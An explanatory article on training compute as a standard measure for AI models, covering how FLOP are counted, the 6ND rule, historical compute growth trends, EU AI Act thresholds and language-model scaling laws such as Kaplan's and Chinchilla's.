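# Training compute as a standard measure for comparing AI models

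## What is training compute, and what does a FLOP count?

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that computers perform to train an artificial intelligence model. Its unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, such as one addition or one multiplication. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists training runs from 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP for the smallest version of Google's LaMDA to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about 760,000 times as much, for the largest version of Google's PaLM.

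Researchers use training compute to compare models that differ in size, age and design, because a count of operations doesn't depend on which chips a developer used or their price. Regulators also use it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the EU's AI Act says that a model that generates text, speech, images or video may count as "general-purpose" if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP, which would give its provider legal duties.

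### How a language model trains

A language model is a neural network, a stack of layers that each take in a list of numbers and turn it into a new list. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) follows the standard description, in which each layer consists of simple processing nodes and the connections between nodes have adjustable strengths, called weights. Weights make up nearly all of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. The number of parameters is usually written as N.

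Text enters the model as tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A common word may be one token and a rare word several. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its collection of 16.2 billion words came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word. D is the number of tokens that a model processes in training, including repeats. For example, the European Commission's guidelines for providers of general-purpose models (2025) describe a small model whose developer had 61 billion tokens of text and ran through them 164 times, which makes D about 10 trillion.

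Training begins with a forward pass, in which the model's layers process the tokens in sequence and the model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary as its prediction of the next one. The text already contains the true next token, so the training program can score the prediction at once. This score, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. A model that gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39. A model that has learned nothing and gives equal probability to each of 50,257 tokens has a loss of about 10.8. Some papers instead give perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Perplexity is perhaps easier to picture, since a perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain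 as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

The backward pass then starts from the loss, moves back through the layers, and calculates how much the loss would change if each parameter were slightly larger. The training program uses these results to adjust every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, once per batch of text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports batches of 3.2 million tokens for the largest version, so training on 300 billion tokens took only about 100,000 adjustments.

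Developers repeat this cycle in stages. The first, pretraining, uses a large and varied body of text. For a leading model, it lasts weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Pretraining produces a base model that is good at continuing text, and post-training then shapes that model for use. One part of post-training, called fine-tuning, applies the same procedure to smaller, chosen datasets. Another part is reinforcement learning, where the model writes answers, a scoring method rates them, and the training program shifts the parameters to make highly rated answers more likely. The ratings may reflect human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly. Reinforcement learning uses compute differently from pretraining, because writing the answers takes a good deal of forward-pass arithmetic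 before any parameters change. Conventions differ on which of these stages to include in a published total.

### FLOP and FLOP/s

A floating-point number is a whole number of limited length multiplied by a power of a fixed base, as in scientific notation. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment" that involves such numbers. This is broader than ordinary practice, because "assignment" would include storing a number. The Commission's formula for language models counts multiplications and additions but not assignments, as researchers do. The Commission also asks providers to count every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers, so multiplying two 16-bit numbers counts the same as multiplying two 32-bit numbers.

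FLOP measures a quantity of arithmetic, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures speed, just as kilometres measure distance and kilometres per hour measure speed. Careless spelling has caused a lot of confusion between the two. Brown and colleagues write "flops" for the total arithmetic in a training run, while *Transformer Math*, a guide from the open research group EleutherAI, uses "FLOPs" as the unit for the speed of a set of chips. The word "compute" is also ambiguous, because people use it for the speed of a processor or for the hardware itself as well.

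Training compute is a total number of operations, measured in FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The Commission's guidelines put the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, at 989 trillion FLOP/s. GPT-3's training took about 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. At peak speed, one H100 would need about ten years to do that training and a thousand would need under four days, but the training compute would be the same. Real chips run well below their peak speed, so the actual times would be longer.

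A FLOP total depends on how multiply-adds are counted. Nearly all of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running sum, and many chips do both in a single instruction. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from the research organisation Epoch AI, counts a multiply-add as two FLOP because chip makers count it that way when they state peak speeds. Some measuring software counts it as one, so its totals are half what the usual convention would give.

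The other is the petaflop/s-day, a unit common in papers from around 2020. It looks like a speed and is in fact a quantity: the work that a machine running at one petaflop/s, or 10^15 FLOP/s, does in a day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so

10^15 × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

Brown and colleagues give GPT-3's training compute as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which converts to 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's guide rounds one petaflop/s-day up to 10^20 FLOP. That is fine for rough work, but it would make the GPT-3 figure 3.64 × 10^23 FLOP, about 16 percent too high.

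### Why six FLOP per parameter per token

A short formula gives the training compute for most language models, and it can be derived from a single layer. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 500 outputs, every input connects to every output, so there are 1,000 × 500 = 500,000 weights.

In the forward pass, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. With 1,000 inputs, computing one output takes 1,000 multiplications and about as many additions, or about 2,000 FLOP. Computing 500 outputs therefore takes about 1,000,000 FLOP per token, or two FLOP per weight, since each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. For a layer like this, Epoch AI also counts one operation per output for a constant term and another for the simple non-linear function that follows. These 1,000 extra operations can be ignored because they are only about 0.1% of the total.

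The backward pass computes two things at this layer. By the time it gets there, it has already computed how the loss depends on each of the 500 outputs.

1. It needs the effect of each weight on the loss, since that is what the training program will use to adjust the weight. For any one weight, this is the input on one end of the connection times the loss signal on the other. The program adds the product to a running sum for the batch. That is one multiply-add for each of 500,000 weights, or 1,000,000 FLOP.
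2. It needs the effect of each of the 1,000 inputs on the loss, because those inputs are the outputs of the layer below, which has its own weights to adjust. Each input feeds all 500 outputs, so its effect is a weighted sum of 500 signals. A thousand such sums cost another 1,000,000 FLOP.

So the backward pass takes about twice as many FLOP as the forward pass. (The lowest layer can skip the second job because it has no layer beneath it, but this makes little difference in a deep stack.) Altogether, the layer uses 3,000,000 FLOP per token for 500,000 weights, or six FLOP per weight. Adjusting the weights also takes some arithmetic, but it happens only once per batch of millions of tokens, so it adds almost nothing per token.

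None of this depends on the numbers 1,000 and 500. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a textbook chapter written at Google DeepMind, does the same calculation for matrices of any size and gets the same six. If every layer costs six FLOP per weight, a model with N parameters costs about 6N per token, and a training run over D tokens costs

C ≈ 6ND.

Kaplan and colleagues used this estimate in 2020, and the Commission's guidelines now offer it to companies as a way to check whether they have reached a legal threshold. Running the trained model needs only the forward pass, so each token takes about 2N FLOP.

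The derivation assumes that each parameter is used in one multiply-add per token and that all other operations add little computation. The first assumption fails for designs that send each token through only part of the model, and the second becomes less accurate for very long inputs.

### The rule applied to GPT-3

With 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, GPT-3 comes out at

6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

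Brown and colleagues published a figure of 3.14 × 10^23. The small gap is due to rounding, because their calculation uses a more exact count of 174.6 billion parameters.

This agreement does not test the rule, because Brown and colleagues used the same rule to calculate their figure and did not measure what their chips did. They multiplied parameters by tokens, then by two for the multiply-add and by three for the forward and backward passes together, which gives the factor of six. They left out attention, the step in which the model compares tokens with one another, on the grounds that it typically uses less than 10 percent of the total. The omission appears to be smaller for GPT-3, since Kaplan and colleagues' formula for attention compute, applied to GPT-3's dimensions, adds between 1 and 2 percent. The published number is therefore a good estimate of the arithmetic that the model's design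 required.

Because the rule multiplies two quantities, very different models can have similar totals. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* has a good example in Gopher and Chinchilla, both from DeepMind. The table compares them with GPT-3 and an unnamed small model that the Commission's guidelines label "Model E".

| Model | Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Training compute (FLOP) |
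|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.14 × 10^23 |
| Model E | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 325 billion | 5.46 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 5.63 × 10^23 |

Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but was trained on about four times as many tokens, so their total training compute differs by 3 percent. Model E has about a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters but took roughly 17 percent more compute to train, because its developer trained it on 120 times as many tokens. Ranking these models by parameter count gives a different order from ranking them by training compute.

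### An input to training

Training compute measures an input to a model, so neither ranking shows how good the models are. The formula counts tokens without regard to their quality, so a billion tokens of garbled web text add as much to the total as a billion tokens of careful prose. It also leaves out the skill of the people who designed the run. More training compute may well tend to produce a better model, but researchers had to establish that by experiment.

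Under the European guidelines, a model for weather forecasting or transcribing speech can also exceed 10^23 FLOP of training compute and still not count as general-purpose if it cannot do a broad range of tasks, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains. Regulators use the threshold because a company can estimate training compute more easily than anyone can list every ability that should make a model general-purpose.

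A model's ability can also change while its training compute stays the same. Many recent models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and they often do better when they can write more. This extra computation happens when someone uses the model, so it doesn't count toward training compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of the improvement since January 2025 to computation during use and to post-training, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more pretraining.

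## Why did researchers begin comparing models by training compute?

Researchers can describe the scale of an AI project by the number of parameters in the model, how long the chips ran, how much electricity they used or how much money the developer spent. These measures are easier to picture than a count of arithmetic operations, but each depends on something besides the amount of training, and in the 2010s those other things changed fast. Chips improved with every generation, and a few companies began to spend far more than everyone else.

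### Parameters, chip time, energy and money

In *Green AI* (2019), Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues argued that researchers should report how much work went into a result as well as how accurate it was. They wanted a measure that would stay the same across laboratories, dates and hardware. The parameter count does, but it leaves out the data, so *On the Opportunities of Green Computing* (2023) treats model size as only a partial measure.

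The number of operations per parameter also varies between designs. Schwartz and colleagues compared two image-recognition networks, AlexNet from 2012 and ResNet from 2015. AlexNet has more parameters, but it needs far fewer operations to process an image and is much less accurate. Most of AlexNet's parameters are in layers that use each parameter once per image, while ResNet's layers apply the same small sets of parameters at many positions in the image.

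Chip time does reflect the amount of data, but it also depends on how fast the chip is. It is usually measured in GPU-days, where one GPU-day is a day of work by one graphics processing unit, the type of chip that most developers use for training. Training AlexNet took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 chips, or about 11 GPU-days. An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed more than 600 times as high, so at the same utilization (the share of peak speed that a run achieves) it would finish the same arithmetic in about 25 minutes. Running time also varies with what else the machine is doing.

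Electricity use has the same problem, because chips differ in how much energy they need per operation. Carbon emissions also depend on the local power supply, so the same training run can produce different amounts depending on where and when it takes place.

Prices distort money as a measure of scale, though it is perhaps the most natural one. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collected rough outside estimates of training costs: $12 million for AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II, and $4.6 million for GPT-3. Yet GPT-3 used nearly three times as much training compute, according to Epoch AI's figures. The price of computation also keeps falling. Chip performance per dollar has risen 49 percent a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, so a dollar now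 buys more than three times as much computation as it did then. As a result, costs grow more slowly than compute. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the most compute-intensive runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, well below most estimates of the growth in compute.

A count of operations avoids most of this, because it follows from the model's design and the amount of training data. Schwartz and colleagues recommended it for that reason, but noted that it ignores memory, which can also limit what researchers can run, and that two programs implementing the same model may do different amounts of work. The count is also a poor measure of how long the work takes, because some designs let chips do more of it in parallel than others.

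### OpenAI's "AI and Compute"

In May 2018, a year before *Green AI*, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez made influential early use of the measure in *AI and Compute*, published on OpenAI's website. They wrote that progress in AI is driven by new algorithms, data and compute. Algorithms and data are difficult to track, but they called compute "unusually quantifiable", so they could measure at least one of the three. This is partly an argument from convenience. They did not show that compute matters more than the other two, although they observed that within many existing fields more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance.

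Researchers counted the compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of one chip or the capacity of the biggest data centre, because they expected it to correlate best with how powerful the best models were. A company with an enormous data centre may be unable to use all of it on one model, because developers can only split a training run across so many chips at once.

Amodei and Hernandez chose results that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough information to estimate that compute. These criteria appear in the original chart's caption, which was reproduced by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Sevilla and colleagues count 15 systems in the sample. Because the sample was designed to include unusually large projects, the trend describes the upper end of the field.

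For most of these systems, Amodei and Hernandez counted the operations in a forward pass, tripled the number to include the backward pass, and multiplied by the number of training examples. For the rest, they multiplied the number of chips by peak speed, training time and an assumed utilization, usually 33 percent for GPUs. Where they could, they did both. For AlexNet, which went through 1.2 million images 90 times, counting operations gives

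1.2 × 10^6 × 90 × (0.75 × 10^9 multiply-adds) × 2 × 3 ≈ 5 × 10^17 FLOP,

and chip time gives

2 chips × (1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s) × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5 × 10^17 FLOP.

The methods do not always agree so well. They gave 22 and 31 petaflop/s-days for a Google project that searched automatically for good network designs. Amodei and Hernandez aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three, which was enough to measure the growth they were studying.

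Amodei and Hernandez found that training compute grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program of 2017, doubling every 3.4 months. If it had doubled every 18 months, as chip performance does under a common version of Moore's law, it would have grown only 12-fold, so faster chips explain a small part of the increase. They attributed most of it to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs, while the large ones from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100.

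They also listed important results that had needed little compute. One was the transformer, introduced in a 2017 paper and later used in GPT-3 and most other language models. Its training took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, or about 7.7 × 10^18 FLOP, around one twenty-thousandth of what their figures imply for AlphaGo Zero, which appeared the same year. In 2019, OpenAI added older systems going back to 1959 and found that training compute had doubled about every two years up to 2012, though it considered those estimates accurate only to an order of magnitude.

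OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, the last point on its trend line, now looks less certain. The 300,000-fold increase implies about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, but Epoch AI's table of models lists 6.5 × 10^20, more than 200 times less. With that figure, compute grew only about 1,400-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, with a doubling time of nearly six months. The table doesn't explain the difference, but Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* (2024) notes that most of the program's compute went into simulated games that generated training data, so the estimates may differ because only one includes those games. OpenAI's result doesn't depend on AlphaGo Zero alone. The same table lists Google's translation system of September 2016 at 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP, and growth from AlexNet to that system still gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months.

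In *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), Alex Lyzhov added later models to OpenAI's chart and found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Continuing the earlier trend would have required a run roughly 100 times as large as GPT-3's.

### A larger sample

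Sevilla and colleagues repeated the analysis with 123 "milestone" systems from 1952 to 2022. To qualify, a system had to involve learning, have experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to be notable, for example for having more than 1,000 citations or for its historical importance. Systems from 2020 onwards were too new to have gathered many citations, so the researchers used their own judgement. They estimated compute with OpenAI's methods and counted only the final training run. To allow for errors, they fitted the trend 1,000 times, each time multiplying every estimate by a random number between one half and two.

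They divided the history into three eras. From 1952 to 2010, training compute doubled every 21.3 months, close to Moore's law. After 2010, as deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) took off, the doubling time for ordinary models fell to 5.7 months. They also saw a separate group of very large models from big companies, beginning with DeepMind's AlphaGo in late 2015. Training compute for this group started at about 100 times the ordinary trend and then doubled more slowly, every 9.9 months.

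The case for a separate large-scale era is the weakest part of the paper. Sevilla and colleagues picked out the very large models by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that would select them, and they say they are not confident in the distinction. When they tried other thresholds, the group's doubling time stayed between 10.3 and 11.6 months. The slower growth therefore depends little on the choice of threshold, but treating these models as a separate group remains a matter of judgement.

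Doubling times can be hard to compare with later studies, most of which give growth per year. If compute doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of

2^(12/T)

in a year. A doubling time of 5.7 months is therefore 4.3-fold growth a year, and OpenAI's 3.4 months is about 11.5-fold. Over five years, the first rate multiplies compute by about 1,500 and the second by about 200,000.

### Why the doubling times differ

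Sevilla and colleagues investigated the disagreement by fitting their own data over OpenAI's period, from AlexNet in September 2012 to DeepMind's AlphaZero in December 2017. With 31 systems, about twice OpenAI's sample, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4. When they extended the period to February 2022, which brought in 93 systems, the doubling time rose to 5.7 months. The choice of period alone can therefore account for most of the gap.

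When fitted separately, growth after 2017 was not much slower than in the earlier years. Training compute doubled every 4.5 months, faster than the 5.7 months for the whole period. The line for the whole period is flatter than the line for either part because the later line starts some twenty times lower than the earlier one ends, at 5 × 10^19 FLOP compared with about 10^21.

The mix of models explains the drop. Seven of the 31 systems in OpenAI's period were very large, and all seven came from roughly its last two years, where they affect the slope of the line most. When Sevilla and colleagues separated them out, the doubling time for ordinary models barely changed, from 4.5 months before the end of 2017 to 4.2 months after it. For the very large models, it rose from 3.0 months to 8.7. On this account, OpenAI's line was steeper because it began among ordinary models and ended among very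 large ones.

Sevilla and colleagues prefer this explanation to a single trend that slowed down. They note that a single trend failed to predict the years after 2017, as Lyzhov had found, and that spending on the largest projects departed from earlier practice. Their explanation is plausible, but the samples are small. For the 31 systems in OpenAI's period, the 95 percent confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 2.8 to 6.2 months, which includes both studies' headline figures.

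### The trend in late 2026

The dataset from *Compute Trends* grew into a public database, which Epoch AI's *AI Models* describes. By 2024 the database held three times as many compute estimates as the original dataset, and Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024. For frontier models, defined as those among the ten largest by training compute at release, growth slowed to 4.2-fold a year after 2018, or to 3.3-fold if the analysis included two AlphaGo programs that Epoch AI considered outliers.

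On 2 December 2026, Our World in Data, a publisher of statistics on long-run global trends, presented the database, which then contained 1,102 notable models. Training compute for these models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, doubling every 5.7 months. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimated training compute, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, or 3,000 times GPT-3's total.

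| Source | Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 addendum | Well-known older results | 1959–2012 | 1.4× | about 2 years |
| Sevilla and colleagues | All milestone models | 1952–2010 | 1.5× | 21.3 months |
| OpenAI, 2018 | Selected large results | 2012–2017 | 11.5× | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Ordinary models | 2010–2022 | 4.3× | 5.7 months |
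| Sevilla and colleagues | Very large models | 2015–2022 | 2.3× | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
| Our World in Data | Notable models | 2010–2026 | 4.3× | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, dashboard | Frontier language models | 2020–2026 | 5× | 5.2 months |

The agreement between 2022 and 2026 is weaker evidence than it appears because the later studies build on the earlier data. The definition of a notable model has also widened. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* includes any model that cost over a million dollars to train, a criterion that Sevilla and colleagues did not use. About half of the notable models have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models, which most readers would want data on.

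### What a forecaster can do with the trend

The simplest way to use the trend in training compute is to extrapolate it. In 2024, Epoch AI recommended four- to fivefold growth a year as a baseline for forecasts and tested it against past data. Starting from GPT-3 in May 2020, fourfold growth gives about 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and fivefold growth gives 3 × 10^25. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25. OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time would have given nearly 3 × 10^26.

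That test relied on hindsight, because the growth rate came from data that already included GPT-4. Someone working in June 2020 would have found 3.2-fold growth a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. Those rates give estimates for GPT-4 from about 8 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP, a much less useful range.

The baseline does worse on the years since 2024, which are a fairer test. The largest model in Epoch AI's data at that time was Google's Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023 and estimated at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Growth of four to five times a year from there would give 2.3 × 10^27 to 4.2 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, but the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is less than half the lower figure. A model with no estimate may be larger, or growth among the largest models may have slowed. The fivefold annual rate on Epoch AI's dashboard does not settle this, because a six-year average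 would be slow to reflect a recent change.

Regulators can also use the trend to estimate how many models a legal threshold will cover. Epoch AI identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP. It projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

Knowing where the growth in training compute comes from helps with longer forecasts. Epoch AI split the growth into more chips, faster chips and longer training runs, and found that more chips accounted for about 40 percent of it among the ten largest models. The number of chips used in training cannot outpace chip production forever. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, half the rate of frontier training compute, so the biggest runs are taking up a growing share of the supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs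 don't use most AI compute* argues that this share can still grow, but that within a few years the leading companies may hold so much of the world's compute that their growth will depend on total production.

The trend covers only final training runs, and developers also use a lot of compute on experiments before those. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, used less compute in its final run than GPT-4.5. But according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, because OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A forecaster who looked only at final runs could have wrongly concluded that OpenAI was cutting back on compute.

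It is also unclear what fast growth in compute implies about future abilities. Amodei and Hernandez took their trend as a reason to prepare for much more capable systems. Ben Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, replied that the trend could equally support the opposite conclusion. If the improvement people had already seen in AI had taken far more compute than they thought, each unit of compute had achieved less than they thought. Growth that fast would also run into limits sooner. *On AI and Compute* summarises an argument by Ryan Carey, who had noted that the compute available per dollar was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly than the compute used in these projects, so the trend depended on companies spending more and more.

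Garfinkel expected progress to slow fairly soon if nothing major changed, but so far it has not. On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, the best models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models that reason in writing before answering appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way. But much of that gain may come from better methods, so it doesn't refute his point about returns. A chart of compute over time cannot show how much a tenfold increase improves performance. To measure that, researchers have to vary the compute and compare the results, as Kaplan and colleagues did for language models in 2020.

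## How do scaling laws relate model size, data and performance?

Kaplan and colleagues trained language models and found that their loss fell as a power law with model size and the amount of training text. Researchers fit formulas of this kind, called scaling laws, to small training runs and then use them to predict the loss of larger ones.

### Power laws

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a given factor always multiplies another quantity by a fixed factor. Suppose that the loss L depends on a quantity X, such as the number of parameters, according to

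L = k / X^α.

Doubling X multiplies L by 2^(−α), whether X goes from one thousand to two thousand or from one billion to two billion. The constant k sets the overall level of the loss, and the exponent α sets how fast it falls as X grows. Quadrupling X halves the loss if α is 0.5, but lowers it by only 7 percent if α is 0.05.

Taking the logarithm of both sides gives

log L = log k − α log X,

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. This is why papers on scaling laws use logarithmic axes, where every tenfold increase covers the same distance. On ordinary axes a power law drops steeply and then flattens, and it is hard to tell by eye from other curves that do the same. On logarithmic axes, a researcher can see at once whether the points lie on a line, and can extend that line to values of X that nobody has tried.

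### Separate laws for parameters, data and compute

Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting the tables that turn tokens and their positions into lists of numbers. Their datasets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. To measure the effect of model size, they trained each model on the full dataset until its loss had nearly stopped falling. To measure the effect of data, they trained one model design on subsets of different sizes and stopped each run when the loss on unseen text no longer improved. To measure the effect of compute, they took the lowest loss that any model had reached with each amount of compute.

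Each set of results fitted its own power law. In the data law, D is the number of tokens in the dataset, without repeats.

| Quantity | Fitted law | Fall in loss from doubling it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | 5.1% |
| Data | L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | 6.4% |
| Training compute | L = (2.7 × 10^28 / C)^0.050 | 3.4% |

The figure for compute comes from the exponent alone:

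2^(−0.050) = 0.966,

so doubling the compute leaves 96.6 percent of the loss. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11 percent, and halving it would take 2^20, or about a million, times as much. The exponent includes a correction for batch size, because most of the runs used one batch size that wasn't the most economical. Without the correction the exponent is 0.057, and doubling the compute lowers the loss by 3.9 percent.

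The laws for parameters and data hold only when nothing else limits performance. If only the model or only the dataset grows, performance eventually stops improving. The compute law already accounts for this because it uses the best model at each compute budget.

The shape of a model had little effect on its loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. If shape had mattered more, N and compute would both have been poor summaries of a model's design.

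Loss cannot follow a pure power law forever, because the power law falls towards zero and some of what people write is unpredictable. Kaplan and colleagues found that two of their own laws would eventually conflict. Their recommended way of using compute added only slightly more text as compute grew, so at some point the compute law gave a lower loss than the data law allowed for that much text. They estimated that this would happen at about 10^4 petaflop/s-days, or 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and expected their laws to fail there or earlier. GPT-3, which came out a few months later, used more than a third of that amount.

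### Hoffmann and colleagues' formula

DeepMind's researchers followed with a larger study. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They wanted to know how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between a larger model and more text. They tried three methods:

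1. They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time. At 1,500 levels of compute, they then noted which model had the lowest loss.
2. They fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and trained models of many sizes with each. At a given budget, a small model sees many tokens and a large one sees few. When plotted against model size, the losses form a valley, so they fitted a parabola and read off its lowest point.
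3. They fitted a single formula for the loss to the final results of all the runs.

In every case the best model size and the best number of tokens grew at about the same rate. The best N was proportional to C^0.50 by the first method, C^0.49 by the second and C^0.46 by the third. A developer with four times the compute should therefore roughly double both. (Kaplan and colleagues' exponent was 0.73, which puts most of the extra compute into model size, and the gap comes largely from how the two groups ran their experiments.)

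The third method's formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where D is again the number of tokens processed in training. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

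Those constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from the position and colour of the dots in one of the paper's charts, then fitted the formula again. They got

L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366.

One reason for the difference was that β had been rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent for a typical run. The other was that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which Hoffmann's team confirmed. The original constants imply training on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, in line with the first two methods and with the model that DeepMind went on to build.

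### How compute fixes the best model

The formula has two inputs, N and D, but because C = 6ND, choosing N for a fixed C also determines D. The best choice can then be found in four steps.

1. Replace D with C/(6N), which leaves N as the only unknown:

   L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β.

2. Find the lowest point. As N grows, the second term falls and the third rises, because a larger model leaves compute for fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where a small change in N makes these two effects cancel. Setting the derivative to zero gives

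   αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

3. Solve for N and D:

   N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (C/6)/N, where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

   With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, G is 0.1196 and the exponent is 0.5126.

4. Put N and D back into the formula. Both variable terms shrink at the same rate as C grows, so they combine into one:

   lowest L = 1.817 + 0.215 × (10^23/C)^0.178.

The last line depends only on C. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that training Gopher, DeepMind's earlier model, took 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. For that much compute, the equations give an optimal model with 72 billion parameters, trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, with a loss of 1.974.

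Doubling the compute lowers the part of this loss that depends on compute by about 12 percent. But at Gopher's compute budget, most of the loss is the constant 1.817, which more compute can't reduce, so the total falls by only 0.9 percent. Kaplan and colleagues' law has no constant term, so doubling the compute lowers its predicted loss by 3.4 percent at any scale.

The same formula gives the loss for other ways of splitting Gopher's training compute between model size and data. The last column shows how much compute the best split would need to reach the same loss.

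| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss | Compute needed with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion | 343 billion | 1.2 | 1.993 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| 72 billion | 1.33 trillion | 18 | 1.974 | 5.8 × 10^23 |
| 20 billion | 4.8 trillion | 240 | 1.991 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| 7 billion | 13.7 trillion | 2,000 | 2.031 | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| 1.7 billion | 56 trillion | 33,000 | 2.134 | 1.1 × 10^22 |

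Loss changes little near the best model size, so a developer doesn't have to hit that size exactly. Kaplan and colleagues similarly found from their own equations that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20 percent more compute to reach a given loss. Models far from the best size waste much more. A run that divided compute well between model size and data could match the loss of the model in the bottom row with a fiftieth of the compute.

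### Gopher and Chinchilla

Gopher's split of compute between model size and data was close to the one in the top row of the table. All three of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods implied that Gopher was much too large for its compute budget and that the best size was between 40 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers tested this by training the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla with about the same compute.

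Chinchilla did better on nearly everything they measured:

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions, after 64 examples) | 28.2% | 35.5% |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 74.5% | 77.4% |
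| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.2% | 80.8% |
| PIQA (common sense) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on only 4 of the 57 MMLU subjects and 4 of the 62 BIG-bench tasks. It also takes about a quarter as much compute to run, because it has a quarter as many parameters.

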